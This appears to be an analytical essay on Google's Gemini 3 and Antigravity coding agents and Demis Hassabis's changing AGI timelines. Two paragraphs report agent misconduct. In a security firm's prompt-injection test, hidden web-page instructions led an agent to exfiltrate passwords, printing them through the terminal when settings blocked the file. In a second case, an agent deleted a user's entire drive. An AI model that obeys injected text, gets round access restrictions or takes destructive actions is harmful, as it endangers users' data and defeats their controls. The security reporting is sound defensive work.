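Antigravity, Google's application for coding agents, quickly attracted many users. Google reported more than 1.5 million weekly users on its *Q4 earnings call*, just over two months after the launch. By July 2026 there were more than 2.4 million, according to AllMind, which published a transcript of that quarter's call. The number grew about 60% in less than six months, from a base that Google built while the product was free.

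The figures don't show how much work people gave the agents or which company's model they used. Some users clearly came for Anthropic's Claude models. In *Google AI Mode*, a forum thread from early 2026, a user complained that their allowance for Anthropic's models had dropped from 100% to 40% overnight and would not be restored for five days.

From the start, users were hitting usage limits that reset every five hours, Fortune reported. Mowshowitz had worse problems with the agents themselves. His code would not compile, and the agent did not use its browser to look up what it needed for debugging, though he acknowledged that his request might have been unfair. He expected to go back to Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

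The more serious problems came from the freedom Antigravity gave its agents. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated one within days of the launch in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025). Its researchers hid instructions in tiny print on a web page presented as a technical guide. When a user asked an agent to follow the guide, the agent also followed the hidden instructions, collected passwords from the user's project and sent them to an outside website. Antigravity's settings barred the agent from opening the file with the passwords, so it printed the contents through the terminal instead. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. Google had warned users about the risk, but Antigravity's agents could still read web pages, open files and send data, which is all the access an attacker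 needs to steal information.

An agent could also do damage without an attacker. The Register's *Google's vibe coding platform deletes entire drive* (2025) reported that a user asked Antigravity to clear a project's temporary files and lost everything on the drive. He had chosen a setting that let the agent run commands without asking him first.

The Next Web's *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform* (2026) described version 2.0 of Antigravity, which Google announced in May with a redesigned desktop application, a command-line version and a kit for building custom agents. At the same time, Google retired its older command-line tool, Gemini CLI, for consumers. Some existing users complained that the update had disrupted their work, and in another forum thread, *Antigravity seems to be soft-deprecated*, users accused Google of abandoning the product. The new version and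 the rising number of users make that hard to believe, but the complaints suggest that some early customers did not trust Google.

A developer who had finished projects with both Claude Code and Antigravity gave a more favourable comparison in *Bought AI Pro Annual Plan for Antigravity after using Claude Code*, grading Antigravity B+, or perhaps A− for projects that were mostly user interface. The main attraction was the price, since four family members could use it for less than $20 a month.

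Only the early evidence concerns Gemini 3 Pro itself, because Google soon replaced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google had moved Antigravity to Gemini 3.1 Pro and then, in May, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster model that beat 3.1 Pro on almost all coding benchmarks. On 3 March, Sloan (2026) complained in *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini* that Google had suddenly announced it would retire Gemini 3 Pro, less than four months after releasing it. Sloan, a novelist who also writes software, still preferred the Gemini models for their speed, price and versatility. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were tuning their models heavily for coding agents, while Google was building something more general.

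Coding agents in general did catch on. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarised a 2026 interview in which Karpathy said they had been only "kind of helpful" until a turning point in December 2025. That was a month after Gemini 3's release, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in between, so Google deserves at most part of the credit.

### Did the agents raise output?

Two studies from 2026 measured how AI coding tools in general affected programmers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that developers had not simply traded quality for speed. But pull requests are an imperfect measure of output at a firm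 with such a target, because developers can reach it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the result, and faster coding does not by itself shorten those jobs. A firm can therefore double its pull requests and still release only a little more software, so the two studies are compatible.

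On Google's July earnings call, Pichai said that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to complete two years of work in three months with Antigravity. This was a projection for one team, which Pichai had picked as an example.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google said in October that AI was writing most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

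These figures support the launch post's description of Antigravity as "an active partner" better than they support the demonstrations in which agents finished a feature alone. They also fit Mollick's prediction well. By late 2026, agents were writing most of the code at Google, but programmers were still directing most of the work. Pichai's forecast that agents would carry out complex tasks within a year had come true for software, if "on a user's behalf" can include that much supervision.

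Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could have become important to the work in the weeks after the October report, or it could have been doing a growing share of the work while overall progress stayed on trend. The October account is stronger evidence because Google DeepMind based it on measurements, and a real acceleration should eventually show up in the same index.

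### Google's position a year later

The Gemini app added many more users than Antigravity. It had 650 million monthly users when Gemini 3 launched and 750 million by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported 950 million in July, 46% more than at the launch eight months earlier.

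Better models probably helped, but the app also gained popular tools for making images and videos, and Google could promote it through Search and Android. Gemini 3 Pro had a more direct success with developers and businesses. Google said in February that the model was its fastest-adopted ever and processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Some of that increase may have come from longer answers and reasoning rather than more use.

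The lab that built the models had a harder year. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship, was months behind its planned June release. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to co-found a company that would automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals, who had seen "no walls in sight" in November, went with him.

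Google reorganised Google DeepMind on 5 August. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with more time for AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development, reporting to Pichai. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news. Despite the delays, Google had its Gemini 4 models out by the autumn and was soon back at the front of the field, but it had not kept the lead that alarmed OpenAI in November 2025.

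## How do the claims fit Hassabis's forecasts of when AGI will arrive?

On the day Google called Gemini 3 a big step toward AGI, Hassabis said the model had not changed his forecast. He had spoken before the release to Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast. In the episode *Google's Gemini 3 Is Here* (2025), he said that Google had made the fastest progress in the industry since the Gemini series began, and that the new model was on the track he expected. He still thought AGI was five to ten years away and would need one or two more research breakthroughs. One of these might involve world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can simulate it.

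### How can a big step leave a forecast unchanged?

Suppose a driver has 500 kilometres to go and expects to average 100 kilometres an hour. After an hour she has covered 100 kilometres, a fifth of the journey, but her estimated arrival time stays the same because it already assumed that progress. She would revise it only if she had driven faster or slower than planned.

Forecasters can treat a new AI model in the same way. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. They would have given a model as good as Gemini 3 a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI is five years away, and 80% if it is ten. By Bayes' rule, the launch changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:8, so the probability of the earlier date rises from 50% to only 53%. The change is small because such a model was likely to appear by now in either case, even though it may be far better than its predecessor.

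Hassabis had another reason not to change his forecast. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that the missing breakthroughs would be as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Google built Gemini 3 largely by improving methods it already had, so the model's success is good evidence that those methods still work but helps only a little in predicting when someone will discover a new one.

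The launch post and the forecast are compatible. Google had been releasing about one generation of Gemini a year, and at that pace it would release five to ten more in the time Hassabis forecast for AGI to arrive. But outsiders can't check whether Gemini 3 was on track without a record of what Hassabis had expected it to do.

### What did he forecast, and when?

Hassabis's forecast at the launch of Gemini 3 was longer than the one he gave at the start of 2025. In the earlier forecast, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was three to five years away. By the middle of the year, he told WIRED there was a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years.

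Hassabis gave two different answers at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, reported his answer as five to ten years. But according to the Forum's transcript of a debate with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the moderator reminded Hassabis that he had once put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, and Hassabis said his view was much the same. The two answers don't fit together well, because a range of five to ten years starts after the end of 2030, by which time he had put the chance of AGI at about 50%.

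In April, Hassabis told the podcast 20VC that his expectations had not really changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. Versolexis has the transcript, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported the same answer. In May, he named the year 2030 at a Stanford event that McDowell (2026) published in June. The automated transcript has "20, 30", but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* gives the year correctly.

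His next two statements gave no dates. One was in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and the other was in the message to staff about his change of role, which appears in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In October he gave The Wall Street Journal his shortest forecast, which Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

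| Date | What he said | Source | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | Kantrowitz | 2028–2030 |
| Mid-2025 | 50% chance within five to ten years | WIRED | even odds by some point in 2030–2035 |
| 18 November 2025 | five to ten years | Hard Fork | 2030–2035 |
| 4 December 2025 | "like 5 to 10 years away" | Axios | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | "five to ten years away" | Kantrowitz | 2031–2036 |
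| January 2026 | "still on the same kind of timeline" | World Economic Forum | even odds by about 2030 |
| April 2026 | "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | Versolexis | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | Business Chief | 2029–2031 |
| July 2026 | "probably only a few short years away" | Hassabis | none |
| August 2026 | "close at hand" | Google | none |
| October 2026 | two to three years | Kanchwala | 2028–2029 |

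Some of the differences may only be in phrasing. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2031 could truthfully answer either "a very good chance within five years" or "around 2030". Statements without a number are even harder to compare. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Hassabis as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", which could describe either Gemini 3 or AGI.

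The October forecast is a real change, though, because it ends before the launch forecast begins. If Hassabis had kept to the years he gave at the launch, he would have said roughly four to nine years in October 2026. Instead, he moved the early end of the range about two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier.

The Journal compared Hassabis's new forecast with one of three to five years from earlier in 2026. That matches what he said in May but not what he said in January, and Kanchwala noted that other outlets reported longer forecasts from him at Davos and at a February summit in India. The Journal's comparison therefore understates how much his forecast has changed since the launch.

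### Why did he shorten it?

Hassabis mostly credited AI agents. He said in May, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path and that 2029 was now possible for AGI. He told the Stanford audience that agents had become genuinely useful that year and that several developments he had expected later were already coming together.

He had also become less sure that AGI needed another breakthrough. In December he suspected that it would take one or two, and in January he still leaned that way. By April he put the chance that something was missing at about 50/50, though in the same interview he also said that some big things were still missing. Whether AGI needs a breakthrough matters a great deal for the date, because companies can plan to build larger models but can't schedule a discovery.

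AI could shorten the wait further by helping with its own development. Hassabis told Axios that AI systems were not yet improving on their own, but that there was "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

None of these reasons depends on Gemini 3 in particular. Hassabis praised the model by name at Davos because he thought Google finally had AI that might be powerful enough for a product, an everyday assistant in smart glasses.

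His vaguer statements are weaker evidence of what he believed, because he was also trying to persuade people. He wrote the July essay to call for an AI watchdog led by the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In it, he repeated a line from Google's May conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an era that AGI would transform. He had already told Axios that he chose such terms partly to get governments and economists to take the subject more seriously.

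### What does he mean by AGI?

At Davos, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI would need all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. It would have to come up with a theory like general relativity, or create a new genre of art as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body, and said robotics was still a long way from it.

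Kantrowitz objected that such a system would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because different people have done each of these things, and he used "superintelligence" only for abilities that no human brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. But nobody has been Einstein, Picasso and an elite athlete at once, so a system that met his definition would have a wider range of abilities than any person who has ever lived.

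Others set a much lower bar for AGI. Sam Altman told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that the term was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree we had already passed it. Hassabis rejected this and said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". The launch post he had signed two months earlier came close to using it that way, since it introduced a product by referring to AGI without defining it.

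The World Economic Forum's council on AGI uses a working definition that covers only digital tasks. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council, said on the Forum's podcast that some systems already met it to some extent, although they could not switch between tasks as people can. Gemini 3 was much closer to AGI by that definition than by Hassabis's.

### Which of the missing abilities did Gemini 3 advance?

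In January 2025, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AI models still lacked reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a distant goal into smaller ones). He also said they were inconsistent and could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. A year later, the only reasoning improvement he asked for was in *long-term* reasoning, and he had added continual learning to the list of missing abilities. Gemini 3's gains on tests such as ARC-AGI-2 partly explain why reasoning in general was no longer such an obvious gap.

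Gemini 3 also made a clear advance in planning, judging by the vending-machine simulation and METR's time horizons. But Hassabis had much longer plans in mind, such as a student spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years.

Gemini 3's record on consistency was mixed. It scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate. Soon after the launch, Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's own podcast that AI systems were still "very uneven", at PhD level in some subjects and below high-school level in others, according to StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)*. In April he added that a model could answer a question correctly and then fail at something elementary when the wording changed.

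Google made less progress on memory. Gemini 3 Pro still missed most of the details it was asked to find in the longest documents it could take in. Hassabis called such long inputs "a bit brute force" because the model has to keep everything, whereas the brain keeps what is important.

Gemini 3 did not advance continual learning. The numbers that make up the model stay fixed after training. When Karpathy finally got it to accept that the year was 2025, the correction lasted only for that conversation. At Davos, Hassabis described Personal Intelligence, a new Google feature that lets Gemini use a person's own data, as a first baby step. He wanted a method that would change the model itself over time, and said that nobody had yet solved this.

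Hassabis said on 20VC that the difficulty is adding new knowledge to a system that took months to train. The brain seems to do this partly during sleep, when it replays the day's memories and combines some of them with existing knowledge. DeepMind had solved a simpler version of the problem with AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that could build on what it had learned, but he did not know whether the same methods would work outside games.

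Hassabis thought another kind of system was more promising for world models. When he was asked on Google DeepMind's podcast which existing system was close to AGI, he named the image generator Nano Banana, though Kantrowitz had expected him to name Gemini 3. Hassabis explained that a program that makes realistic pictures or video must have some grasp of how objects and liquids behave, and that AI would need this knowledge to plan in the physical world.

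### Could AI pass the Einstein test?

The launch benchmarks did not show whether Gemini 3 could invent hypotheses, the last of the missing abilities, because they measured performance on tasks that people had already set. Hassabis has proposed a test in which a system learns only what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and then has to make the discovery itself.

Reports of the October interview describe two versions. In Kanchwala's, the system's knowledge stops in 1911 and it must arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), its knowledge stops in 1901 and it must reproduce Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity. The 1911 version gives the system a considerable head start, since Einstein had by then published special relativity and predicted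 that gravity bends light.

Either version would be hard to run. Researchers could not use Gemini 3 because it learned about relativity in training. They would have to train a new model on old texts alone, and a single modern footnote could reveal the answer. They would also have far less text than today's models learn from, so the model might fail for lack of material rather than lack of creativity. A pass would be much more informative if the researchers had kept later knowledge out.

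AI has since done something that looks close to this in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

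Hassabis had explained in January why such results would not satisfy him. He said it did not matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems AI solved, because coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one. The Navier–Stokes problem is far more difficult than most of Erdős's, but people had also posed that problem.

His distinction is useful but not sharp, since mathematicians often have to invent new ideas to prove an old conjecture. His test depends on where the central idea came from, which is disputed in this case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If OpenAI is right, its agents showed more of the inventiveness Hassabis was looking for than if Buckmaster is right.

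### Is the shorter forecast believable?

In January 2025 Hassabis listed several abilities that AI still lacked and, in his next answer, said that AGI was three to five years away. The list itself is the main reason to doubt this forecast. Researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades, and papers on hierarchical planning in machine learning go back to the early 1990s. Hassabis did not explain why researchers would solve all of them so quickly, or how he knew that the list was complete.

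Forecasting each ability separately shows how much Hassabis was assuming. Suppose four problems remain and each has a 70% chance of being solved within three years. If they are independent, the chance of solving all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the problems are related. A better form of memory might also help with continual learning and planning, and AI that speeds up research would help with all of them. But even if either all four were solved or none were, the chance would be no higher than 70%.

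Predictions of rapid progress in AI have often been wrong since the 1950s, though some were only early. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. That did not happen even at Anthropic until a year after the predicted date, when the company reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

Hassabis also has a good record with long-standing problems. He told the Stanford audience that when DeepMind began work on predicting the shapes of proteins, biologists had spent 50 years collecting data and most people thought a solution was at least 10 or 20 years away. His team solved the problem within a few years with AlphaFold. But unlike a general ability to invent theories, predicting protein shapes had a clear goal and known answers to learn from.

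This was also the main disagreement between Hassabis and Amodei at Davos. Amodei expected AI to take over coding and then AI research, so that each generation of models would speed up the next. He had forecast a model that could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he did not think he would be far wrong. Hassabis answered that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the results, while checking a result in chemistry may require an experiment, which takes time.

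Other forecasters have shortened their estimates too. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

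These forecasts concern different milestones, and the forecasters see much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. But the other forecasters had no new job at Google to explain and no launch to promote, so it is less likely that Hassabis shortened his forecast for those reasons alone.
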